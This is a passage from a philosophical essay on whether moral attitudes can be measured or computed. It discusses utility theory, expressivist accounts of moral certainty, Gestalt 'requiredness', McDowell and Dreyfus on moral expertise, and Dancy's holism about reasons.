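A preference for tea over coffee is neither true nor false, but decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, represents preferences by numbers and calculates with them. Anyone who thinks that approval and disapproval can't be measured because they are not beliefs must therefore explain how they differ from preferences. Some expressivists don't think the difference is great. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Dreier and Alex Silk use preference to give moral attitudes their structure. In *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist*, Silk takes the rankings that linguists use to analyse words such as "ought" and interprets them as preferences.

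### What a utility number means

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard result on measuring preferences in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The skylight story can illustrate it. Suppose Ana thinks it would have been best for the neighbour to pay for J.'s diving course, next best to give him lunch, and worst to do nothing. Her ranking does not show how far apart the three are. To find out, we can ask her to compare a guaranteed lunch for J. with a gamble that gives him either the course or nothing. If she is indifferent when the chance of the course is 70%, we can assign 0 to doing nothing, 1 to the course and 0.7 to lunch.

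The method works for all outcomes and gambles if her preferences satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.
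4. Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble offering A to an otherwise identical gamble offering B.

The theorem states that someone satisfies all four axioms exactly when we can assign numbers, called utilities, to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. The zero and unit of these numbers are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. We could equally give Ana's three outcomes the values 10, 17 and 20, so it is meaningless to say that she values lunch 70% as much as the course. But on either scale, the step from nothing to lunch is seven-thirds the size of the step from lunch to the course.

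Utilities also omit much that people might expect a measure of approval to include. If Ben's number for lunch is 0.9, he does not necessarily care more about lunch than Ana does, because the theorem fixes each person's scale separately. The numbers also do not measure felt intensity, since Ana may be seething and Ben calm even when they rank every gamble the same way. Her 0.7 may also partly reflect caution about gambling with other people's interests.

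Moral attitudes sometimes seem to violate the axioms, including independence. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection that later writers illustrate with a mother who has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The axioms imply that she should be indifferent between tossing and choosing, since the coin only mixes two outcomes she ranks equally. One response is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Tom gets the treat after a fair toss" differs from "Tom gets the treat because his mother picked him", and once we distinguish them her preferences fit the theorem again. This is reasonable here, but a theorist who can redescribe outcomes without limit can make almost any set of choices fit.

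### Priorities that no amount of money outweighs

Some people say that no gain in comfort could justify any loss of safety. They rank options lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words, comparing safety first and using comfort only to break ties. If safety and comfort can each take any value from 0 to 1, no assignment of single real numbers to the options can reproduce such a ranking, as Gérard Debreu pointed out in *Representation of a Preference Ordering by a Numerical Function* (1954).

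This is because, at any level of safety, the most comfortable option must get a higher number than the least comfortable, and there is always a fraction between two different numbers. At a higher level of safety, even the least comfortable option outranks everything at the lower level, so the gap between its number and the most comfortable option's lies above the earlier gap and contains a different fraction. Each level of safety therefore needs its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century, so there are too few fractions for all the levels.

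An ordered pair of numbers can represent the ranking. We write down each option's safety and then its comfort, and compare comfort only when safety is equal. If safety comes in whole-number grades, a single number is enough, since we can add half the comfort score to the grade and no amount of comfort will lift an option into the next grade.

Gambles bring the problem back because probabilities vary continuously. Someone who would not accept any chance of a death for the sake of £10 violates the continuity axiom. Melvin Hausner showed in *Multidimensional Utilities* (1954) that a person who violates continuity but satisfies the other axioms still has utilities, but each is a list of numbers compared in dictionary order. A lexicographic attitude is therefore quite tractable mathematically, but it is much harder to follow in practice. Driving to a cheaper shop slightly raises the chance of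 killing a pedestrian, so price would hardly ever affect the choices of a person who really gave safety this kind of priority.

### Choices that a small bonus does not settle

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who lived only for him, and leaving to join the Free French. Suppose that after long thought he prefers neither. He does not seem indifferent either, because if he were, any small advantage to one option would make him prefer it, and it seems absurd that he should leave his mother because the journey turned out to include a free meal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and if it is sound, his preferences are incomplete.

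A critic can reply that one choice is better by the student's own standards and that he has not worked out which. That may be true of some hard choices, but it is less convincing when a person has thought for months and expects to learn nothing more. Other philosophers say that "better" is vague. Ruth Chang says that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

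Whichever diagnosis is right, we can describe the student's preferences mathematically by using several scales at once. For example, we could score his options twice, first with more weight on his mother and then with more weight on the war.

| Option | More weight on his mother | More weight on the war |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 6 |
| Leave | 6 | 10 |
| Leave, with a free meal | 6.1 | 10.1 |

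We then say that he prefers one option to another only if it scores higher in both columns. He prefers leaving with a meal to leaving without one, but he has no preference between staying and leaving, with or without the meal. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved more generally that a set of utility functions represents incomplete preferences over gambles in this way if those preferences satisfy suitable forms of the other axioms. The scores don't determine whether the student should stay or leave, because his preferences don't determine it.

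### Taboo trade-offs

Psychologists have looked for people who refuse to make such comparisons. For *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to judge Robert, a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy, Johnny, or on other hospital needs, such as equipment and salaries. In another, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

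When Robert had to choose between two lives, participants thought better of him if he took his time. When he had to choose between a life and money, they thought worse of him for taking his time, even if he went on to save Johnny. Participants were therefore judging how he decided as well as the outcome. Two administrators who both paid for the transplant could get different ratings because one had seriously considered the alternative. Assigning a utility to each outcome alone would not capture this difference, but assigning one to each outcome together with how Robert reached it would. Participants readily expressed their outrage on numbered rating scales.

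Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied trade-offs in *Protected Values* (1997), using questionnaires that asked whether people would still oppose acts such as destroying natural forests if the acts brought great benefits. They define a protected value as one that a person says should not be traded for anything else, especially money. People with protected values tended to be insensitive to quantity. They might say that destroying a large area of forest was no worse than destroying a small one. They also tended to get angry at the thought of the act and to deny that refusing it would mean any real loss.

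Insensitivity to quantity is hard to explain if a protected value is just a very high price. If one forest is worth a billion dollars to someone, two forests should normally be worth more. A lexicographic ranking doesn't predict this insensitivity either, since a person who puts forests before everything else should care a great deal how many there are. The answers look more like a fixed penalty for violating the value, regardless of the size of the violation, and we can write such a penalty into a formula as easily as a price.

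Later work suggests that absolute prohibitions are less firm than people say. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) that many people gave up an absolute prohibition after trying to think of counterexamples. People also accepted trade-offs when the harm was small or unlikely enough compared with the benefit. A true lexicographic priority would rule out such trade-offs. Some respondents may have had neither a rate of exchange nor a strict ranking in mind when they first answered, and meant only to show which side they were on.

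### Sure of a small wrong, unsure of a great one

Preferences can thus have a rich numerical structure. Michael Smith argued in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002) that moral judgments have more structure than desires can supply. A woman may be nearly certain that fiddling her taxes is slightly wrong. She may be far from certain that eating factory-farmed chicken is wrong, but think that if it is, it is very wrong. Her judgments differ in certainty (how confident she is) and importance (how wrong she thinks the act is). They may also differ in stability (how well her confidence would survive new information and reflection).

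A cognitivist can easily account for the certainty, importance and stability of a moral judgment. Someone who judges an act wrong has a belief, which she holds with more or less confidence, and how wrong the act is is part of what she believes. But if her judgment is a desire that people not do the act, it seems to vary only in strength and stability. Suppose the desire's strength is certainty multiplied by importance. Then certainty of 0.9 about a wrong of size 2 gives 1.8, and so does certainty of 0.3 about a wrong of size 6, so two very different judgments would be the same desire.

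Non-cognitivists cannot explain moral certainty by equating it with stability. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, describe someone who is always certain of her moral opinions but changes them with whichever newspaper she has been reading. Gibbard's appeal to plans does not help either, because it is doubtful that plans come in degrees. For example, a person either intends to spend Monday in Paris or does not.

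Another way to get more structure is to use desires about desires. Perhaps to judge that one ought to keep promises is to desire to desire to keep them. The strength of the inner desire would then represent how important one takes keeping promises to be, and the strength of the outer desire would represent how certain one is that one ought to keep them. Smith objects that we could just as well assign these roles the other way round. MacAskill and his co-authors add the case of a demon who will harm your family unless you desire to keep all your promises. You would then badly want that desire, but you would be no surer that you ought to keep them all.

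### Asking a better version of oneself

Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, replies by adding a belief. On one of his two accounts, someone who judges that she ought to give up smoking wants to do what an improved version of herself would want her to do. She also believes that this improved self, who might be cleverer and fully informed, would want her to give up. Her certainty that she ought to give up is her confidence in this belief, and the importance she gives to it is how strongly she thinks her improved self would want it. The strength of her own desire to stop is a third quantity, and if that desire is weak, she suffers from ordinary weakness of will. The account remains non-cognitivist because calling the other self "improved" expresses an attitude.

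This handles everyday doubts well, but MacAskill and colleagues object that it covers only doubt about a factual question, namely what a certain hypothetical person would want. The smoker could be sure of the answer and still wonder whether this person's wishes settle what is right. Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, offers the Muggletonians as people who would wonder. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, this religious sect thought reason and knowledge so harmful that its members would have taken a fully informed version of themselves for something like Satan.

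Ridge therefore lets each speaker's attitudes determine what counts as an ideal advisor. He sees that this leaves out how certain a person is of her own conception of an ideal advisor, but he thinks the omission is minor and doubts that ordinary people have a clear idea of such certainty. This dismissal seems too quick, since anyone who hesitates between judging acts by their results and judging them by the principles behind them is uncertain what an ideal advisor would care about.

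In 2007 Ridge tried to close the gap by making certainty depend partly on how strongly a person wants to follow the advisor, relative to her other desires. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson replied with the example of falling in love. Suppose a woman's desire to follow the advisor has a strength of 6 and her other desires average 3, a ratio of 2. She falls in love, her other desires now average 6, and the ratio drops to 1. Ridge's account implausibly implies that she is now less certain of all her moral judgments, including that cruelty is wrong, even though she hasn't changed her mind about morality. Ridge could use the absolute strength of the desire instead, but then depression, which weakens desires generally, would make people less certain that cruelty is wrong, which is also implausible.

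### Degrees of being for

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, builds on Schroeder's division of disapproval into the attitude of being for something and the thing one is for, such as blaming. The strength of the attitude represents how certain someone is that an act is wrong, and the severity of the blame represents how wrong they take it to be. Someone who is strongly for mildly blaming tax cheats is nearly certain that cheating is a minor wrong, while someone who is weakly for severely blaming chicken-eaters suspects that eating chicken is terribly wrong. Sepielli argues that any version of non-cognitivism that has a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem and some related problems about consistent probabilities can also solve Smith's problem.

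In *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, Bykvist and Olson (2012) raise several of the earlier objections against this proposal. A depressed person may be less strongly for praising charity work but remain just as sure that it is right. A utilitarian may be certain that murder is wrong but oppose blaming murderers because he thinks blame makes people unhappy. People can also be surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than that they ought to maximise happiness, but it is hard to say what it would mean for an ordinary belief to be stronger than a state of being for something.

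Bykvist and Olson's most interesting objection concerns the top of the scale. Certainty has a maximum, usually set at 1, but however much a person wants something, we can imagine her wanting it more. Sepielli borrows a solution from probability theory, where the statement that it will rain or not rain has a probability of 1. He proposes that everyone is likewise for "blaming or not blaming" to degree 1. But then someone who is for blaming promise-breakers to degree 0.9 must be more for "blaming or not blaming them" than for blaming them. Bykvist and Olson find this absurd, and compare it to wanting "to be happy or not to be happy" more than one wants to be happy.

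The absurdity arises because adding an alternative affects desire and probability differently. "A or B" is at least as probable as either one. But a child who wants a bicycle more than a book should want a parcel containing one or the other less than the bicycle and more than the book. If being for is like desire, its degree should not rise when we add "or not". If it does rise, being for resembles belief in this respect, and Sepielli would have to explain why it is not belief. He could say it is an unfamiliar attitude with some features of each, but then comparing it with desire would no longer help us understand it.

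Staffel (2019), in *Expressivism, Normative Uncertainty, and Arguments for Probabilism*, says that expressivists must find an attitude that comes in degrees and defend rational constraints on those degrees. A standard argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability uses bets. Suppose that a man is 70% sure that it will rain tomorrow and 70% sure that it will not. He should be willing to pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. He then spends £1.40 and is certain to get back only £1. A man who is strongly for blaming meat-eaters and also strongly for not blaming them does not obviously face a similar loss.

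### Measuring approval and disapproval separately

In *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, Makins (2021) questions Smith's assumption that an attitude varies only in strength at any one time. Psychologists had long measured attitudes on a single line from "dislike" to "like" when, in 1972, K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides separately, because a midpoint score may come from someone who feels nothing or from someone who feels strongly both ways. Makins gives the example of Leontius, who, in Plato's *Republic*, longs to look at some corpses by the road and is disgusted by them at the same time.

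Makins holds that ambivalence can serve as moral doubt. A confident judgment that something is slightly good might be mild approval with no disapproval, while an unsure judgment that something is extremely good might be strong approval with a fair amount of disapproval. This account needs neither an ideal advisor nor a second kind of attitude. But a hospital administrator with one liver and two dying boys may be quite sure that saving either is permissible and still feel torn. People can also be in doubt without feeling torn, as when they first hear of an unfamiliar financial practice and have no idea whether it is wrong. Ambivalence seems to be a real quantity worth measuring, but not quite the one Smith asked for.

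### Betting that lying is wrong

In *Normative certitude for expressivists* (2018), Ridge gives up his earlier account and argues that everyone had accepted too much of Smith's challenge by looking for certainty inside a single judgment. Decision theorists often identify a person's certainty instead with a pattern in her preferences as a whole, roughly the odds at which she would bet.

Frank Ramsey showed in the 1920s how preferences can reveal degrees of belief as well as utilities. His method starts with something a person does not care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. Suppose she prefers cake to fruit, but does not mind whether she gets cake on heads and fruit on tails or the reverse. She must then think heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey then uses gambles on the coin to compare the differences in value between other outcomes, and uses those values to work out how likely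 she thinks anything else is.

Ridge considers a choice between $500 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000 if lying is wrong and $100 if it is not. Suppose that a man is indifferent between the two and that each extra dollar matters to him equally. If p is his certainty that lying is wrong, then

1000p + 100(1 − p) = 500,

which makes p four-ninths, or about 44%. Falling in love need not affect this figure, and the same method measures his certainty that it will rain, so moral and factual certainty share a scale.

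One difficulty is that no bookmaker could settle a bet on whether an act is wrong. Ridge answers that people can have beliefs that give moral truths practical consequences. A man who believes that liars suffer in the afterlife if lying is wrong effectively bets that it is not wrong whenever he tells a lie. For an atheist, we might instead suppose that he wants to do the right thing, whatever it is, and see what he would give up to do it. Offering a bet can also change the certainty it was meant to measure. If a man came to believe that he would get money for banging his head on a wall, he would also become more confident that he was about to do it. But this is equally a problem for measuring ordinary beliefs.

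*Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (2020) replies that Ridge's proposal faces severe difficulties that do not arise for cognitivists. The proposal does require expressivists to solve the Frege–Geach problem first, as Ridge acknowledges, because a person can bet on whether lying is wrong only if they can believe conditionals such as "If lying is wrong and I lie, I will suffer". Sepielli's solution has much the same requirement. Ridge's method would give non-cognitivists as good a measure of certainty as cognitivists have if attitudes had enough logical structure for such conditionals. Otherwise, none of the rival accounts looks adequate.

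Smith's problem would still be a strange reason to think that morality resists measurement, since he starts from the fact that moral judgments vary along three dimensions and objects that desires have too few. Someone persuaded by him can keep the dimensions and drop non-cognitivism. Wolfgang Schwarz leans that way. He suggests that moral words reflect an ordering of possibilities, and that people have genuine beliefs about that ordering, held with degrees of confidence.

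### When one number is not enough

A single scale cannot accurately represent the attitudes of the lexicographic ranker, Sartre's student or Leontius, but a list of numbers, a set of scales and a pair of scores, respectively, can. Even intransitive attitudes can be described mathematically. Suppose someone thinks breaking a promise is worse than telling a lie, telling a lie is worse than gossiping, and gossiping is worse than breaking a promise. We cannot assign numbers to these acts that put them in order of badness, but a table showing which act in each pair she thinks is worse represents her attitudes completely, just as a table can represent the rules of rock, paper, scissors.

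An attitude can be represented mathematically as long as there are definite facts about it, even if the person's answers are unstable. If a woman condemns the same lie on some days and excuses it on others, we can record how often she does each and what she had been reading. If her answers depend on how the question is worded, as many answers about protected values seem to, we can record the wording too. There would be nothing to record only if there were no fact about what she would approve or disapprove of in any circumstances, and it would then be hard to say that she had a moral view.

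These descriptions are easy to produce, however. A complete table of a person's comparisons may be as long as the list of cases she has judged, and it does not predict her verdict on the next one. A utility scale is more useful because we can use the axioms to infer many of her choices from a few. When an axiom fails, we usually have to ask her more questions to predict as much. If her verdict on each new case depended on everything about it, in a way we could not infer from her earlier verdicts, we might have to ask her about every case.

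## Evidence from moral experience: grasping a situation as a whole

Some philosophers and psychologists think that moral verdicts depend on the whole of each case, so no list of principles or earlier verdicts would settle the next one. Their evidence comes largely from what moral judgment is like for the person making it. For example, a woman at a dinner party notices that a joke has hurt another guest. She sees that someone should change the subject and does so, seemingly without adding up the separate features of the evening.

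### Melodies and neckties

The Gestalt psychologists, a school formed in Germany around Max Wertheimer, Kurt Koffka and Wolfgang Köhler, studied experiences of this kind closely. In *Über Gestalttheorie*, Wertheimer (1925) said their theory grew out of work on specific problems in psychology, logic and the theory of knowledge. The theory's central claim is that in some wholes the character of each part depends on its place in the whole.

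A tune is the standard example of a whole that is not the sum of its parts. "Frère Jacques" begins C, D, E, C. If a singer starts on G instead, the notes are G, A, B, G. The two versions have no notes in common, but everyone hears the same tune. A formula can still capture this whole if it refers to relations between the parts. If we record how many semitones each note lies above or below the one before, both versions are +2, +2, −4.

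In *An Analysis of Requiredness*, Köhler (1938) argued that values have the same kind of structure. If a pianist stops a sequence of chords just before the end, listeners hear it as incomplete, and some continuations sound right and others wrong. A man who has bought a suit finds that its colour requires certain ties and rules out others. Köhler called this felt demand "requiredness". It often seems to come from outside the person who feels it. Someone chatting at a party notices that the others have gone quiet because a guest is about to sing, and feels pressure from the whole room to stop.

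Köhler was arguing against the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who held that a thing acquires value when someone takes an interest in it. Perry thought that an observer who attended closely enough to an object's charm or meanness would find that it belonged to his own feelings and not to the object. Köhler replied that attending in this way changes the experience. A listener who picks out an overtone in a sound he first heard as simple has replaced one genuine experience with another, not corrected a mistake. The first experience is no less real because close attention alters it, just as china is no less real than steel because it breaks under a hammer.

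This reply is fair, but it limits what people can learn from examining their own moral intuitions. If analysis changes the experience, a person who looks inward and finds no separate weights has not shown that her judgment used none.

A non-cognitivist can accept most of Köhler's descriptions. Köhler allowed that interests can create the qualities people find in objects. For example, roast meat looks delicious to a hungry skier but repulsive once he has eaten too much. Köhler also distinguished between demands that seem to come from an object and demands that are valid. A few centuries ago, for instance, listeners would not accept a minor chord at the end of a piece, but later listeners did. Because felt demands often conflict, he did not think his observations were an adequate basis for ethics.

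Wertheimer applied the idea to ethics in 1935. According to *Maurice Mandelbaum as a Gestalt Philosopher* (Verstegen, 2000), Wertheimer and Köhler held that a state of affairs can require an action. *Gestalt Justice* (Schlicht, 2001) adds that, on the Gestalt view, feeling and understanding belong together because people want to make sense of their world and then live up to it. If so, the dinner guest's discomfort may be part of how she understands the joke.

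Schlicht gives an example where the rest of the situation determines whether a change makes things better or worse. Suppose a tax break for childless married couples is unjust. Taking it away from everyone would then be an improvement, but taking it away only from Muslim couples would add a second injustice. In his account, people judge an act by the rules for acts of its kind, and judge those rules by higher ones, such as a rule of equality. The verdict depends on the whole arrangement, but two levels of fairly simple rules can produce it.

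The American philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum, who taught alongside Köhler at Swarthmore College, wrote the fullest study in this tradition, *The Phenomenology of Moral Experience* (1955). Verstegen reports that Mandelbaum preferred "fitting" to "required". Mandelbaum distinguished direct moral judgments, which a person makes when she has to act, from removed ones, which she makes as a spectator. The neighbour in the skylight story had to make a direct judgment when lunch was on the table and J. was on the roof. Readers of the story have time to reflect and make a removed one, so their experience may be a poor guide to his.

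### What a kind person knows

Mandelbaum described how fittingness feels, and McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that no set of rules could replace the ability to perceive it. He starts from the idea that a kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. Kindness does not require sparing someone's feelings when doing so would deny another person something they have a right to. To be reliably kind, a person must therefore also be sensitive to fairness, and by the same reasoning to everything else that matters morally. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single complex sensitivity.

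McDowell, following Aristotle, thinks it quite implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook can be codified in general principles. If this person's knowledge were a set of such principles, we could deduce each of her verdicts from a principle and a fact about the case. But however subtle the code, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically would strike its own author as wrong. This could happen without any change in her outlook, because the code never captured it.

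McDowell suspects that readers will resist this because they think that judging consistently means following a rule that someone could state. He challenges this idea with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, sincerely believing that he is doing the same thing as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both our rule and his. Giving him another rule for interpreting the first would not help, since he could interpret that one in an odd way too. On McDowell's view, people continue the series in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, it is not a defect in moral judgment that it depends on it more obviously.

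The argument removes one reason for thinking that there must be a moral code, but does not show that there is none. McDowell argues that there is none because exceptions keep turning up, but this is evidence only about the codes people have tried. Wittgenstein's example also cannot show that moral judgment is not computable, because it applies equally to adding 2, which a pocket calculator can do.

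McDowell also describes silencing, which takes the place of weighing. When a virtuous person misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble, the friend's trouble silences the pleasure of the party rather than outweighing it, so for now the party gives her no reason to go. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, connects this idea with particularism and defends McDowell's view that moral reasons do not depend on an agent's desires. Silencing differs from adding up fixed weights, but a formula can represent it by giving the party a value of 3 when nobody needs help and 0 when a friend does. McDowell allows that the size of a danger affects whether courage requires a person to face it. If courage does require it, the danger then gives the person no reason to hold back. An algorithm could work in the same two stages, first comparing the considerations and then discarding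 those that are outweighed, although McDowell would deny that anyone could state rules for the first stage.

Non-cognitivists should be careful about borrowing this argument, because McDowell uses it against them. They want to divide the woman's view of her friend into a neutral belief, that the friend is in trouble, and an attitude that moves her to act. Concern for friends is not enough to explain her choice, since she might have had that concern and still thought she ought to be somewhere else. Her whole conception of how to live explains it. But McDowell argues that if nobody can codify that conception, nobody can understand it apart from the way she sees particular cases, so it cannot be the separate attitude that the division requires. He leaves aside a subtler non-cognitivism, which gives up the division and says only that such perceptions depend on human emotions. That version could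 accept that her conception of how to live cannot be codified.

### From novice to expert

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, tried to explain how people acquire abilities of this kind. Their *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991) describes five stages, illustrated with driving and chess.

A novice driver changes gear at a fixed speed. An advanced beginner also listens for the engine racing or straining, a sound that no verbal rule describes well. A competent driver on a curved exit considers the road surface, his speed and how much of a hurry he is in, and decides that he is going too fast. A proficient driver feels at once that he is going too fast and only has to decide what to do about it. An expert takes his foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

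They suggest that if morality is a skill of this sort, it may develop in the same way. A child learns never to lie. Then, in an example from Kant, a killer asks where her friend is, and she tells him. Her guilt leads her to a better maxim, perhaps that one should never lie unless the truth would seriously hurt someone. That maxim also fails sometimes, and after enough experience she tells the truth or lies as the situation demands, without consulting a maxim. In this account, regret and satisfaction gradually change what the learner notices. The process looks a good deal like the first of the two algorithms Cushman borrowed from research on reward, which values an action by its past results. A learning program might therefore do what this theory describes, even though the theory began as an attack on rules.

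The brothers tested the chess part of their model on Julio Kaplan, an international master. He had to add numbers, which he heard as beeps at about one a second, while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own over a series of games. This suggests that strong play does not need much conscious calculation, although only one player was tested, and adding may leave other kinds of thought free. Grandmasters may choose moves by intuition, but algorithms can find better moves by other means. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the best programs are now far stronger than any human.

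Chess also has a result that shows who played better, which ethics lacks. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that an ethical expert is someone who does what accepted ethical experts do and approve. They admit that this definition is circular but think the circularity is harmless. It seems less harmless when two communities disagree, since they will train their learners to feel satisfied by different things.

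The brothers use their model to take sides in a dispute about moral development. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife if he cannot afford to buy it. He ranked highest the answers that appealed to universal principles, such as that the right to life comes before the right to property. Carol Gilligan objected that a girl called Amy, who scored badly, had treated the question as a story about relationships and looked for a solution that the druggist could also accept. Dreyfus and Dreyfus think that Amy was doing what experts do when they look for more information until one course seems obviously right. The principles that Gilligan's subjects did offer tended to be platitudes about making the world a better place, as the model predicts.

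*Two Forms of Deliberation*, a paper on the debate between Dreyfus and McDowell, accepts much of this description but not Dreyfus's conclusion. It points out that he infers from the fact that reflection sometimes spoils a skilled performance that such performances never involve concepts or reasons. An athlete may throw badly when she thinks about her hand, yet still know that she is throwing to a teammate, and why. This inference matters for ethics because we hold people responsible for kindness and cruelty partly on the basis of what they thought they were doing.

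### What people can report about their own judgments

Amy's difficulty in stating principles is weak evidence that she had none. Most English speakers say "the big red ball" and not "the red big ball", though few can explain why. They follow a regular order of adjectives that they learned without hearing it stated.

Vision provides an even clearer case. Around 1960 Béla Julesz made pairs of pictures out of random dots. The pictures in each pair were identical, except that in one of them he had shifted a square patch of dots slightly sideways. Neither picture shows a square on its own, but a person who looks at one with her left eye and the other with her right sees a square floating in front of the background. Her brain must have compared many dots across the two pictures, since the square exists only in the difference between them, yet she is not aware of comparing anything. Marr and Tomaso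 Poggio later wrote an algorithm that recovers the square from the dots.

So when the dinner guest says that she simply saw what to do, her report is good evidence that she did not consciously reason her way there, but it does not reliably show whether her brain first combined separate pieces of information. This would not have troubled Köhler, who thought that felt demands had physical counterparts in the brain and presented requiredness as something that a scientific picture of the world could include.

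Reports of experience are more useful for describing what a formal theory has to reproduce. If people find that a motive changes the meaning of an act, or that one reason stops counting when another is present, then a theory that gives each feature one fixed weight probably mispredicts their verdicts, whatever process produces them. We can check this by changing one feature at a time and seeing whether the verdicts change as the theory predicts.

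### When pleasure counts against an act

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, makes claims about verdicts that we can check in this way. His holism about reasons, set out most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), is the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but it may be no reason at all if you learn that he stole it from the library. Dancy also separates reasons from the conditions that let them operate. The fact that nobody forced you to make a promise is not a second reason to keep it, but if somebody did force you, the promise may give you no reason to keep it.

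Pleasure is an example of how holism affects a formula. We can score four ways of treating a dog by how good or bad they are, using invented numbers. P is 1 if the person enjoys the act and 0 if not, and C is 1 if the act is cruel and 0 if not.

| Act | P | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking past the dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Playing with the dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kicking the dog in a temper | 0 | 1 | −5 |
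| Kicking the dog for fun | 1 | 1 | −7 |

Suppose that we try to fit these with fixed weights, so that

score = a + bP + cC.

Playing with the dog is better than walking past it, so a + b must be greater than a, and b must be positive. Kicking it for fun is worse than kicking it in a temper, so a + b + c must be less than a + c, and b must be negative. But b cannot be both, and choosing different scores does not help, because the argument uses only their order.

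One extra term solves the problem:

score = P − 5C − 3PC.

The product PC is 1 only when the act is both enjoyable and cruel. Pleasure now adds 1 to an innocent act and subtracts 2 from a cruel one, and the formula gives all four scores. Statisticians routinely use interaction terms like this.

A defender of fixed weights could rewrite the same formula by counting innocent pleasure and cruel pleasure as separate features, worth +1 and −2. So whether the weights look fixed depends partly on how we divide a situation into features, and a careless division can make a simple pattern seem mysterious.

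Holism therefore rules out simple formulas but not all formulas, because a principle can include the conditions under which a feature counts, as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in *Principled Ethics* (2006). Dancy accepts that holism and principles are compatible in theory. But he thinks it would be an extraordinary accident if morality fit a set of principles with all the exceptions built in, because he sees no limit to the further features that could reverse a reason.

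To illustrate his worry, suppose a situation is described by 20 yes-or-no features. There are 190 pairs of features that might interact, and 1,048,576 possible combinations. A formula with a separate term for every combination could fit any set of verdicts, but it would predict nothing new, just like a complete table of those verdicts. If only a few interactions matter, a formula can be short and useful. Examples like the stolen book show that some interactions exist, but give almost no evidence of how many there are.

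### How anyone learns the word "wrong"

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave a reason to think the number is manageable. Children learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to acts they have never come across, mostly in agreement with other people. They could not do this if wrong acts had nothing in common except being wrong. A child who heard the numbers 4, 19, 23 and 71 from a random list would have no way to continue it. We can extend moral examples to new cases, so there must be a pattern in the non-moral features of wrong acts, even if it is too complicated for anyone to have stated.

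Particularists reply that the pattern may be visible only to someone who already shares the relevant concerns. Described neutrally, cruel acts have no obvious pattern. They include kicks, jokes, silences and gifts, and someone with no idea of why cruelty matters might never see why one gift is cruel and another is not. McDowell's discussion of teaching adds a second reply. Pupils can go on to new cases after remarkably little instruction, and this is harder to understand if they must first work out a formula that their teachers never mentioned and cannot state. McDowell prefers to say that examples and a little talk can sharpen a person's sense of which situations are alike. Particularists have also pointed out that people can learn a concept from typical instances without learning a definition, and that artificial neural networks can learn from examples in a similar way.

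These replies make it plausible that no one will ever write the pattern down, but they are less convincing as arguments that no pattern exists. The pupil learns about the world through sights and sounds, which can be described in neutral terms, and her brain turns them into verdicts. Something therefore links neutral features to her verdicts, even if a full description of it would be long and ugly. Anyone who appeals to neural networks has to accept this, since a trained network is an algorithm.

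### Uncodifiable but computable

A person's moral judgments can be computable without being codifiable. Someone who made a moral judgment every waking minute for 80 years would make about 28 million of them. A table listing every case with its verdict would be an algorithm that matched her judgments perfectly, but it would not be a code of principles, and nobody could live by it. Any finite set of verdicts is computable in this weak sense. McDowell and Dancy can accept this and still deny that anyone could codify her outlook.

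A story in Seo and Thorson's *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* shows how stated rules fall short. Before a dinner party in the 1950s, the playwright Jean Kerr told her sons not to go into the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. They obeyed these rules but ate the daisies on the dining table. A rule against eating the daisies would have prevented this, but not other misbehaviour that she hadn't foreseen.

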